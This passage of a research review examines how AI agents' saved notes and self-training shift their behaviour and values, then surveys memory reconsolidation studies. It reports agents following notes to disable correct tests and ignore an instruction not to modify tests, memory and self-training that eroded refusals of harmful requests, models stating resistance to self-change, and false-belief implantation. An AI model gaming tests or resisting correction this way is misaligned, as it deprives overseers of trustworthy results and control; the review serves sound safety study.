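When agents collected lessons one task at a time, the attack success rate rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the rate for the open model Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly 20 more successful attacks on a benchmark of 657 cases. The agents normally retrieved only three lessons per task, which may explain why the rate did not keep rising as the store of lessons grew. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents retrieve more lessons per task, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose further.

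Liang and colleagues also found mixed results in their experiment with the broken safeguards, where they tested notes after one, five, ten and fifteen repair sessions. Sonnet 4.6 disabled correct tests in 52% of runs after one session and 99% after fifteen. Sonnet 5 stayed at about 80% from the fifth session on, while the four figures for Opus 4.8 were 7%, 8%, 41% and 18%. Each figure comes from only six notes, so one unusually worded note could make a large difference. Experience can strengthen an effect, but neither study found steady growth across models.

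Zhao and colleagues also ran something close to a removal test. To check whether longer inputs alone explained the shift, they removed the lessons and padded the standing instructions to the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks was 37% before any lessons, 51% with lessons collected during use, and 38% with the padding. The residual share is (38 − 37) ÷ (51 − 37) = 0.07. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 0 on the browser tasks and −0.49 on household tasks, where the rate fell below its starting point. Because the weights were frozen, these residuals can come only from chance or the padding, and −0.49 looks large only because the original shift was small.

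When the researchers added lessons from refusing harmful tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the model also completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent became more inclined to act after many examples of acting, and adding examples of refusing shifted it towards refusal.

### A hundred edits to a system prompt

In another experiment, models edited their own instructions for many rounds with little apparent change in their values. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that software loads at the start of a conversation. Each prompt began empty. In each round, the model read the current version, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. Under each version, the model also left a message for its successor.

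Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity repeatedly appeared as stated values in the prompts and remained there through repeated rewriting. Most runs stopped within 20 rounds. The claim about more than 100 edits is based on one GPT-4o run, which Stroganov extended by hand to 101 versions.

The wording in that run changed far more than the substance. In the runs where GPT-4o had to improve itself, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new. Version 50 of the long run, which GPT-4o described as a "remarkable evolution", replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering" but kept the same eight sections.

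This does not contradict the evidence of drift, because Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Liang and colleagues' agents could have kept the word "honesty" in their notes while rewriting correct tests. The pressures also differed, since no user in Stroganov's experiment complained about delays and the models did not collect lessons from completed tasks.

Fixed weights may explain the stability. The same model wrote every version in a run, and these models had been trained to act as helpful and honest assistants, so the values in each version may have come from the weights rather than from the file. A harder test would plant an unusual value in the file, such as putting speed before checking, and count how many rewrites it survived.

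The conversations also show that what models say about themselves can be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times in its prompt and might be overemphasised. When the tester pointed out that the word did not appear there, the model admitted it had made this up.

### Removing every trace of a note

Deleting a note restores the baseline only if nothing else in the agent's files has the same influence. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 facts in three memory systems. Deleting the entry that disclosed a fact reduced the assistant's correct answers about it by 12 to 50 percentage points. But the remaining text was enough to recover the fact 85% to 99% of the time. Even after a cleanup that searched for related entries, the researchers could recover 48% to 86% of the facts.

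Even in a system that stored only the original messages, with no summaries, about 60% of the facts were still recoverable after the search-based cleanup. An experimenter who deletes "I value speed over checking" may therefore leave a dozen small remarks from which the agent can infer the same thing.

Marking a note as withdrawn is even less reliable. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy marked as invalid, together with its replacement. None enforced the mark by default. The old policy could rank above the new one in searches, and it led agents to take an unsafe action.

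A correction can work well when it changes the stored text that the agent uses. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that carried errors from its memory into later work. Correcting the stored text repaired that work without any change to the agent or the model.

### Changed files and fixed weights

The main studies did not all run the same tests of lasting change, and some ran them only in part:

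| Study | Effect without the text | Transfer to new situations | Resistance to challenge | Shown in action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Absent in runs without memory | From coding chores to everyday life | Against a general instruction to be careful | Yes, in simulations |
| Dabas and colleagues | Measured against runs without memory | From personal habits to professional tasks | Against warnings in the prompt, in part | Yes, in tool settings |
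| Tallam, first experiment | Not tested, because the memory stayed | To five workplace dilemmas | Against the restored self-description | No, only in written advice |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mostly gone with padding in its place | From harmless tasks to harmful ones | Not tested | Yes, in simulations |
| Stroganov | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No, only in prompts |

All five studies show changes only to a file or prompt, not to the model. The files had effects that transferred widely, and they changed how the agents acted.

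The evidence on resistance is weaker, because it comes from conflicts between two pieces of text. Liang and colleagues gave the agent standing instructions to check with the user about risky actions when warranted, but it often followed the note instead. In one ImpossibleBench run, a note led Sonnet 5 to dismiss as boilerplate an explicit instruction not to modify tests. Tallam's first experiment also makes more sense as a test of resistance than of removal, since the restored description called for care and the stored memories for speed. None of these studies tested whether giving an agent a good argument against its note changed its behaviour.

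They also do not test whether the same note affects an agent differently when it is labeled as the agent's own, a comparison that matters for self-persuasion. With fixed weights, authorship can matter only through such a label. The act of writing a note could have a separate effect only if it led to a change in the weights, for example through later training on the text.

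## Experiments that train a model on its own text

Once developers train a model on text that an agent wrote, deleting the file no longer guarantees that the model will return to baseline. The training may change the model a little or a lot, depending in large part on what the context contained when the agent wrote the text and what it contains during training.

### How notes reach the weights

The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on its own notes. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller body of text, adjusting its weights to make that text more likely. After training on "I value speed over checking", a model is more likely to write that sentence, but it won't necessarily skip more checks.

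Context distillation targets the behaviour directly. The teacher is the model with the note n in its context, and it answers a set of prompts x. The student starts as a copy of the same model and sees the prompts without the note. Training brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's by minimising:

E_x [ D_KL( p_θ₀(y | n, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ) ]

θ₀ is the teacher's fixed weights, and θ is the student's weights. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. If training brought it to zero, the residual share on those prompts would be 1.

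Developers can also train a model on its own filtered outputs. The model attempts many tasks, a program or a person keeps the attempts that meet some standard, and the model trains on those. This can change a model even if nobody writes a note.

### When a model's own text changes it

Training on a text y moves the weights in the direction ∇log p_θ(y | x), called the gradient, which raises the probability of y fastest. Suppose the model wrote y itself in context x and nobody selected among its outputs. Averaged over everything it might have written, the gradient at the starting weights is:

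Σ_y p_θ(y | x) ∇log p_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇p_θ(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y p_θ(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the rule ∇log p = ∇p / p. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are. A rare output changes the weights more than a common one but is sampled less often, and on average the changes cancel.

The earlier example of the safety check shows what breaks the balance. Suppose the agent skips the check with probability p, and skips make up a share q of the training examples. Measured on the log odds of skipping, the expected push is:

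q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

Without a note, the agent skips in 10% of tasks, so q = p = 0.10 and the push is zero. With the note, it skips in 70%. If developers train on those outputs with the note removed, the push is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and it continues until the agent skips in 70% of tasks without the note. If they leave the note in the training examples, the push is zero, because the agent is trained in the same context in which it wrote the outputs.

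A filter can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent skips the check in 10% of runs, and an impatient user approves all of those runs but only half of the others. Skips then make up 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45) = 18% of the approved runs. If the model fully matches its training data each time, the odds of skipping double each round, and after four rounds the agent skips the check in 64% of tasks, even though nobody has written down that speed matters.

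*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, a 2026 paper, gives the same derivation and calls unfiltered self-training a fixed point. Its method avoids this by adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and by excluding the least likely words.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested the prediction by measuring entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on fewer answers. When the model trained on exact samples and saw each one only once, entropy barely changed over repeated rounds, from 0.292 to 0.296. The usual procedure, which cuts off unlikely words and trains on each answer twice, made the model steadily more certain. Most of this effect came from the repetition, which pulls the model towards the one answer it happened to give.

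The derivation rules out systematic drift, but individual samples still vary. An agent that skips a check 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never skipping it in ten runs, and a model that closely fitted ten such runs would almost stop skipping it. The next round would start from the altered model, and nothing in the procedure would restore the original skip rate.

In the tuition fee example, a model trained on essays it had written freely would keep its average position. Its position would shift if someone had told it to argue for higher fees and then left that instruction out of the training examples. In dissonance theory, the student's reason for writing the essay also matters, but the explanation is psychological. The model's shift comes from the mismatch between writing the essays with the instruction and training on them without it.

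The model's own reasoning can serve as the note. Developers can have the model reason at length about speed and safety, keep only its conclusion, and train it to give that conclusion straight away. If the reasoning tends to change the model's answer, the training will change its weights. This is perhaps the closest a model comes to a person who convinces themselves with an argument and later remembers only the opinion.

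### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on text written by another model can pick up that model's preferences, even when the text is unrelated to them. They called this effect subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical set-up. A small open model receives the instruction "You love cats" and writes sequences of numbers. Software filters out anything that refers to cats. A fresh copy of the same model then trains on 10,000 of these examples without the instruction. When the trained copy is asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats.

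The derivation helps explain this. The teacher had the instruction in its context and the student did not, so if the instruction altered the numbers at all, training on them will generally change the student's weights. A change that makes the teacher's numbers more likely can also make cats a more likely answer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) includes a control in which the untuned model writes the numbers with no trait to pass on. Apart from a format filter, the student then trains on what it would have written anyway, so the derivation predicts no systematic change.

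An agent with a note about speed might spend a month writing code. If its developers deleted the note, removed every mention of speed from the code and trained a model on the rest, the model could still pick up some of the preference. This is speculative, since a favourite animal is very different from a value that guides work. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights. Researchers have found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

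### How deep a trained-in belief goes

A habit that survives the removal test may still be shallow. The most thorough evidence on depth comes from a study of factual beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, introduced one at a time.

One way was prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. Another was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted. The researchers used 40,000 of these for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested the model without the documents in its context.

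For example, one false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Both the prompted and the trained models used most of the false claims in tasks like these, so text in the context did about as well as training on transfer and action.

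The researchers tested whether trained and prompted models would keep their false beliefs when challenged. In one test, they told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained models usually held their position and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, whereas the prompted models often gave way. A trained Qwen3-32B also kept its false beliefs about as often when it thought for up to 1,200 tokens before answering.

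These tests fill a gap left by the experiments with notes, none of which gave the agent a good argument against its note. They suggest that an agent may be easier to argue out of what its note says than the note's effect on its behaviour implies. The comparison with training is slightly biased against prompting, though, because only the prompted model can see the text the claim came from and discount the claim for that reason.

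Training worked better for some claims than for others. After training on documents about a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A third method, which edits particular weights directly, mostly failed to produce a belief that carried over to other tasks. Changing a model's weights can therefore produce a shallower belief than a good prompt does.

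Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal numbers whether it represents a statement as true. A standard probe usually classified the false claims as true after either prompting or training. A stricter probe, designed to detect any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge, identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible trained-in claims, including all those about events after the model's training data ended.

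An agent's notes would make much poorer training material than these documents. The documents' variety was a main reason the beliefs generalised so widely, and training on paraphrases of the same description worked less well. If an agent saved one sentence about speed, its developers would have very little to train on unless they had a model expand it into thousands of different texts.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

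Training can also change how seriously a model takes what is in its context. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims. Before each document, a tag in the system prompt stated the claim. They then used the tag to state claims that the model had never seen in training.

A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

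Part of the rise reflects the second half of that definition, because training made the model less likely to name its source as well as more likely to go along with the claim in the tag. In a smaller experiment, the original model went along with the claim in 30% of responses and did so without naming its source in 8%. After training on 40 claims with 500 documents each, those figures rose to 57% and 32%.

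When a user twice told the model that it was wrong, it abandoned a tagged claim more often than a model trained on that particular claim did. Sutradhar and Roger reduced this gap with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never mentioning the tag. They acknowledge that this may have taught the model not to mention the tag, without strengthening its belief. In a reading of the model's internal activity before the reinforcement learning, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up no more for a tagged falsehood than for a true statement, which is some evidence that the model did believe the falsehood.

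The researchers deliberately chose a learning rate, the size of each step in training, at which belief rose only when the claim was in the tag. Higher rates also raised belief when the tag was absent. In the removal test, a model trained at the chosen rate loses each belief when the text is deleted, even though its weights have changed. A company that trained its agents this way would make every saved note influence them more strongly without storing any of the notes in the model. Sutradhar and Roger present the method as a research tool and do not recommend it for deployed models.

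### From facts to values

These results may not carry over to values. Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what is good or right. A value such as "speed matters more than checking" contradicts no fact about the world, so it might be easier to implant than a false law of gravity. But developers train assistants to be careful, so it would have to compete with a well-established habit. Even for facts about a model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes what someone tells it, because it may simply be going along.

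The training text in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) is closer to a note in which an agent describes itself. The researchers fine-tuned models on dialogues containing self-descriptions that expressed no goals or preferences. Some of these models became more likely to reject changes to whatever the description identified as the model's self and to approve of copying themselves. Training a model on a description of what it is can therefore affect the preferences it states. The models only stated preferences about imagined scenarios, and the researchers did not test whether the models would act on them.

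In other experiments, models quickly took on the opinions in their training text. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured whether models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on subjects such as immigration. They trained a small Llama model on real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. The Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak within the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on a different set of instructions and answers, it became more supportive of immigration.

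Later training on people's preferences between pairs of answers changed these stances much less. The preferred and rejected answers in the usual data expressed nearly the same values, so the model could learn little about values by comparing them. When Bhatia and colleagues built a contrast in values into the pairs, the stances changed. This fits the derivation, since training on text that expresses the values a model already has should do little to shift those values systematically. But the stance a model takes in an answer about immigration is weak evidence of how it is disposed to act.

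Lasting changes can also be hard to detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would seek extra resources or accept human oversight. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A removal test run only with reasoning on could therefore yield a residual share near zero even though the model's disposition had clearly changed.

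The closest match to training on self-written value notes is *Open Character Training* (2025), a method for giving an assistant a particular persona. Given a system prompt, the model writes letters to an earlier version of itself, a biography, and a diary entry about its beliefs and values. The researchers tell it that future versions of itself will recall the diary entry "to ground a sense of self". They then remove the system prompt and train the model on what it wrote. By the derivation, this should change the model, because it wrote the text with the system prompt but trains on it without. However, the persona comes from the developers, and the model writes about it on request.

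No published study appears to have tested the case that matters most for self-persuasion, in which agents write notes about their own values during ordinary work and the model then trains on those notes. Researchers would need to delete the files after training and measure what remained of the notes' effect. They would also need to train a second model on equally strong notes by a different author, to separate the effect of the content from any effect of having written it.

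### What survives when experience moves into the weights

Several 2026 systems train what an agent has learned in text into its weights, then remove the text. They are mostly designed for skills and facts, but their evaluations resemble a removal test because they measure what the agent retains without the text.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, use a "consolidation rate", which is the residual share calculated from test scores instead of behaviour. Their system prompts the model to generate questions for which a text would be useful and to answer them with the text in view. A copy without the text is then trained to match both the answers and the model's internal activity. The model writes its own training material, except in agent tasks, where the questions come from the environment. People prepared the source texts.

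| Text removed after training | Model | Residual share |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instructions | Gemma3 and Qwen2.5 | about 0.95 to 1.00 |
| 50 new facts, added one at a time | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Documentation for 15 software packages | Qwen2.5 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| Lessons from simulated household tasks | Qwen2.5 | 1.28 to 1.33 |
| Lessons from airline and retail tasks | GPT-OSS-20B | −0.92 to 0.39 |

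The ranges cover two versions of the system and, for personas, also two models. The last row shows the problem with small initial effects. The lessons had raised the success rate only from 60.3% to 64.7%, so a fall to 56.3% after training gives a share of almost −1.

The persona experiments are the most relevant to values. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to seek power or to answer as a psychopath would, and nearly the whole effect remained after they removed the instructions. This is strong evidence that a described character can move from the context into the weights. It is weaker evidence that the model acquired a value, because they tested only its answers to questions. For power-seeking, they checked for side effects only by testing whether the writing was still fluent, and they reported no such check for psychopathy.

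Adding further facts did little damage to the earlier ones. In the better version of Cortex, the residual share averaged 0.91 right after each fact was added and 0.89 after all 50 had been added. The system freezes its earlier additions and continues to train on old questions.

Repeated cycles of training can go much worse when each model produces the material for the next. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, studied agents that search the web, turn their experience into written lessons, train on behaviour guided by those lessons, and start again. The common methods improved performance in the first round, but it then collapsed. With one of these methods, the third-round model answered without searching in 64% of cases.

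Training on notes about particular cases, full of web addresses and names, soon left the agent worse than it had been before any training. General principles lasted better. When notes were read in the context, however, the general ones often caused trouble, as when permission to delete one file became "just proceed" in *The Memory Trap*. If general lessons also survive repeated training better, consolidation could preserve the overgeneralised notes and lose the details that would have limited them, though no one has tested this.

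Two other changes helped. Chen and colleagues supplied each lesson only at the step where it applied, and they trained on complete, successful runs by the teacher that had the lessons. The alternative is on-policy distillation, in which the student acts without the lessons and the teacher corrects it along the way:

- teacher's runs: E_{runs of teacher} Σ_t D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t)
- student's runs: E_{runs of student} Σ_t D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

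Here p_t is the teacher's distribution over its next output at step t, and q_t is the student's. If the student has already gone wrong, the teacher ends up correcting details of a bad search. After one update of this kind, the student's runs averaged 21.9 turns, compared with 4.5 for the teacher's. With all the improvements combined, the gains lasted through the rounds that Chen and colleagues ran. In most of the experiments, another company's model, DeepSeek-V4, wrote the lessons, but the step-by-step method also helped when the agent's own model wrote them.

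An agent trained on its own experience may still need its notes. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill by skill. It compared the trained model without its records against the original model with them, and removed the records for a skill only if the trained model did well enough. Three of the five skills passed on a set of questions that require combining several facts. Removing almost all the records immediately after training lowered the score from 71.1 to 66.8. Removing only the records for the skills that passed, just over half of all records, left it at 70.9.

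Yang and colleagues also warn that removing a record doesn't erase what the model has learned from it. Before an agent is trained on a harmful note, someone can remove the note's influence by deleting it and its copies. After training, deleting them would leave the behaviour in place and destroy the easiest evidence of where it came from.

### Self-training and the loss of safety

Training a model on its own work can make it less safe, even when the work has nothing to do with safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after self-training. Every model they tested that had trained on data it generated became less safe on tests of harmful requests. Two of the models came from Absolute Zero, a system in which a single model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. When the researchers checked these two every ten steps for 200 steps,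 safety declined gradually throughout. An agent that trained itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions it had previously refused, and no longer avoided phishing sites.

The likely cause is that training rewards solving a problem but never rewards refusing one, so the pushes no longer balance as they do in the derivation. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when the weights were frozen. Lessons from harmless tasks made agents more inclined to act.

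Memory alone had a large effect too. Shao and colleagues let an agent built on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from ordinary programming work. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The researchers also ran this test on some of the self-trained models, but they used different models for the memory and training experiments, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about which is more dangerous. A clearer difference is that the effect of memory is easier to undo. Clearing the memory would restore the original refusal rate, whereas developers would have to retrain a self-trained model or return to an earlier version.

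### Forecasts of value change

In these experiments, developers decide when to train the model and on what. With continual learning, updates would happen during use. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that these updates could change an agent's values in three ways.

Developers can choose training tasks carefully before release, but a deployed agent would learn from whatever job it had. The essay compares this to people whose work changes them, such as staff who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time.

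Agents might also reorganise their values by thinking about them. The essay uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done this. An agent might begin to do the same when two of its goals conflict or when its instructions don't cover a situation. The essay acknowledges that several other researchers doubt agents will question their goals in this way.

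A mild version of this has already happened in text, when Claude Sonnet cut its own system prompt from 269 words to eight in one of Stroganov's runs. The new prompt read "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Claude seemed to lose no ability in more than 15 test scenarios. But it was condensing values it already expressed, and its weights probably supplied everything it had deleted, so this is poor evidence that reflection would lead a model to new values.

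Finally, values could spread between copies of a model that share a memory or a stream of updates. An agent that wanted to influence the future would have a reason to write notes that passed on its values, so the values of such agents might spread more readily than others. Text is riskier than weight updates in one way, because an agent can copy a file more easily than its weights. The essay still considers weight updates more dangerous overall, because people can read a file and remove it if the agent changes too much.

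An agent might eventually make such updates itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and edited its weights directly, without training. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and the gain did not depend on a prompt. The experiment concerned an ability rather than values. Still, the zero-gradient argument does not cover direct edits like these, because it applies only to training on samples.

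The essay also gives reasons to expect stability. If character training instils good values deeply enough, later learning and reflection may never override them. Developers could also repeat a small amount of character training every day before an updated agent goes back to work. Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which it examines its core values and endorses them, and in that case reflection would make the values firmer.

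The evidence is mixed. Berczi and colleagues found that text in the context had little effect on a firmly trained persona, and Bhatia and colleagues found that later training changed little when it contained no contrast in values. But those studies looked at a persona in conversation and opinions in written answers. Shao and colleagues tested what models did with harmful requests and found that training on harmless tasks made the models less safe.

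The derivation also implies that if an agent's values have drifted, and its developers train it on what it freely writes about what it cares about, the training will on average leave those values unchanged, because the agent writes from the values it has now. To restore the original values, the developers would have to put the original principles in its context while it writes and remove them for training, or train only on the essays that agree with those principles.

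## Memory reconsolidation in people and machines

Developers can choose to train the content of a note into a model's weights. The brain may do something similar automatically whenever a person remembers something. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a memory makes it briefly changeable, and the brain then has to store it again, perhaps altered. If so, a person who recalls an old opinion while arguing against it might overwrite that opinion instead of adding a second one. Agents also retrieve stored text, work with it and sometimes save it again, and several developers now call what their memory software does "reconsolidation".

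### Making rats forget

A new memory is fragile at first. The brain stabilises it through a process called consolidation, which requires neurons to make new proteins. Researchers traditionally assumed that a memory stayed stable after that.

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) challenged this assumption in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. The review *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes their procedure. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot shock. A day later, they played the tone alone in an unfamiliar place, which made the rats recall the shock. They then immediately injected anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, into the amygdala, a brain region critical for fear memories. When they played the tone again the next day, the rats' fear memory was impaired.

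Three control conditions support this result. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone kept their fear, so the drug alone did not destroy the memory. Rats that received it six hours after recall also kept their fear, which suggests that the memory is vulnerable only for a limited time. The procedure worked equally well when the researchers first played the tone 14 days after training, so the drug had probably not just interrupted the original consolidation.

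However, the rats may not have lost the memory itself. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, point to animal experiments in which a second dose of the drug just before the test brought the memory back, apparently because the animals had kept it but could recall it only in the drugged state. Other experiments with rats support the original interpretation, because the lost fear did not return with time or after a reminder shock. The published record may also be too favourable to the theory, since Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2020), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, reported evidence of publication bias in one part of this research.

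### The role of surprise

Recall does not always make a memory changeable. Many researchers think something unexpected has to happen during recall, which they call a prediction error. For example, a tone that once came with a shock now comes without one. This would make sense if reconsolidation exists to keep memories up to date, since a memory that has just predicted events correctly needs no revision. According to the review *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?*, a prediction error appears to be necessary but not sufficient.

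The evidence for this in people is shaky. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to repeat a finding from the same laboratory. Volunteers recalled a fear memory with zero, one or several prediction errors, and then took propranolol, a drug that can weaken emotional memories. In the original study, a single prediction error made the memory vulnerable. The new study found no such effect, but the results from its control groups made the failure hard to interpret.

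No method of recall makes a memory open to change every time. Older and stronger memories tend to resist change, but longer reminders or new stimuli have sometimes made them vulnerable too, according to *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory*. This makes the theory difficult to refute, because a defender can always blame a failed experiment on a reminder that was too short, too long or too predictable.

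### The evidence from people

Researchers can't inject anisomycin into a volunteer's amygdala, so many human studies use new learning after recall to disturb the memory. This method is also the most relevant to self-persuasion, in which new arguments would have to change the memory.

In 2003, Matthew Walker and colleagues had people practise tapping a short sequence of digits, such as 41342, on a keyboard. The next day, one group tapped the old sequence again and then immediately learned a new one. On the third day, this group's accuracy on the old sequence had fallen by about 57%. People who learned the new sequence without first tapping the old one did not get worse.

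Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, repeated the experiment four times with a total of 64 people, once using the original researchers' software. On average, accuracy fell by less than 1%. They then ran three experiments in which 48 people memorised sequences resembling phone numbers or passwords. On a scale where 1 is perfect recall, people who had recalled the old sequence before learning a new one scored 0.64 on the last day, and people who had not recalled it scored 0.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but it went in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, and it matches the usual finding that practising recall protects a memory.

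Defenders of the original finding reply that the effect was only moderate, and that a replication of the same size would have about a one in three chance of missing it. That could explain one failure, but if the four attempts were independent, the chance of all four missing a real effect of that size would be about 1%. The defenders also suggest that differences in design could have mattered, but they raised this only after seeing the results.

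The best-known study of human fear memories has had similar trouble. In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues gave people mild shocks while showing them a coloured square. The next day they showed the square repeatedly without shocks, a procedure called extinction, which normally reduces fear only for a while. One group saw the square once, as a reminder, ten minutes before extinction. Their fear did not return the following day, but it did in people who had no reminder or had it six hours before extinction. Some participants came back a year later, and the benefit seemed to have lasted.

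In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) repeated the main conditions of the 2010 study by Schiller's team with 124 people, half of whom had the reminder. The reminder gave no extra protection against the return of fear. When data collection began, the exclusion rules in the 2010 report ruled out far more participants than Schiller's team had reported. Chalkia's team contacted the original researchers, examined their data and found that the report had misstated the rules. Schiller's team published a correction in 2018, explaining that they had decided whom to exclude by judging each person's skin responses during the study. Even under the corrected rules, they had wrongly included three people and wrongly excluded nine.

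Other attempts have had mixed results. A 2016 meta-analysis that Chalkia and colleagues cite found a small to moderate benefit in people, but smaller studies tended to report larger effects. According to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, only a minority of later studies reproduced Schiller's result. *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* (van Schie, van Veen and colleagues, 2017), a 96-participant study of memories of pictures, also failed to replicate an earlier finding.

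Even when an experiment succeeds, reconsolidation may not be the cause. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, a reminder before extinction reduced fear shortly afterwards, an effect that depended on part of the prefrontal cortex that supports deliberate control. The researchers suggest that a different mechanism produces the later effect. There is decent evidence that recall can make some memories in animals vulnerable to drugs, but much weaker evidence that new learning can rewrite human memories while they are vulnerable.

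### From therapy to self-persuasion

In 2015, Richard Lane, Lee Ryan, Lynn Nadel and Leslie Greenberg nevertheless proposed that reconsolidation explains lasting change in many kinds of psychotherapy. In their account, a patient recalls a painful memory and the feelings attached to it, has a new emotional experience that conflicts with those feelings, and stores the memory and the new experience together. For example, a man who learned as a child that anger leads to rejection might express anger to a therapist who stays calm and friendly. The patient then practises the new response in different situations.

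Lane and colleagues based this proposal on existing research on memory and emotion, not on an experiment with patients. A direct test would give two groups the same new experience, one just after recalling the old memory and the other without recalling it, and follow both for months. The success of therapy alone cannot confirm the proposal, because patients talk about the past in most kinds of therapy and could also improve by learning something new that competes with the old memory. Schiller's procedure, a simple laboratory version of the same idea, has not replicated well.

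Applying reconsolidation to self-persuasion is even more speculative. The student who opposes higher tuition fees might recall her opinion, be surprised at how good a case she can make against it, and then store the opinion again in a milder form. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture. The classic self-persuasion experiments did not vary whether people recalled their old opinion before they wrote, or whether they wrote within a few hours of recalling it. Without those comparisons, a lasting change in attitude is not evidence for reconsolidation.

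Extinction suggests a simpler alternative. Most researchers think it leaves the old fear in place and adds a second memory that competes with it, which is why the fear tends to return in a different setting. The student might likewise keep her old opinion and add a set of new arguments, and what she says would depend on which came to mind. Her old opinion could then come back in another setting, which should not happen if she had overwritten it. This account fits Gawronski and colleagues' evidence that a change of attitude can stay tied to the context in which a person learned something.

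### What happens when a model reads a note

An agent that reads "I value speed over checking" also retrieves something stored, but the steps that follow are different:

| Stage | Reconsolidation theory | Agent with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The brain reactivates the stored memory | Software copies the note into the context |
| Just after recall | The memory is unstable for some hours | The file and the weights are exactly as before |
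| New information arrives | It may alter the memory | It enters the context alongside the note |
| Storing again | The brain makes proteins to stabilise the memory | Nothing happens unless the agent or its software edits the file |
| Interruption | The memory is weakened or lost | The note is still there |

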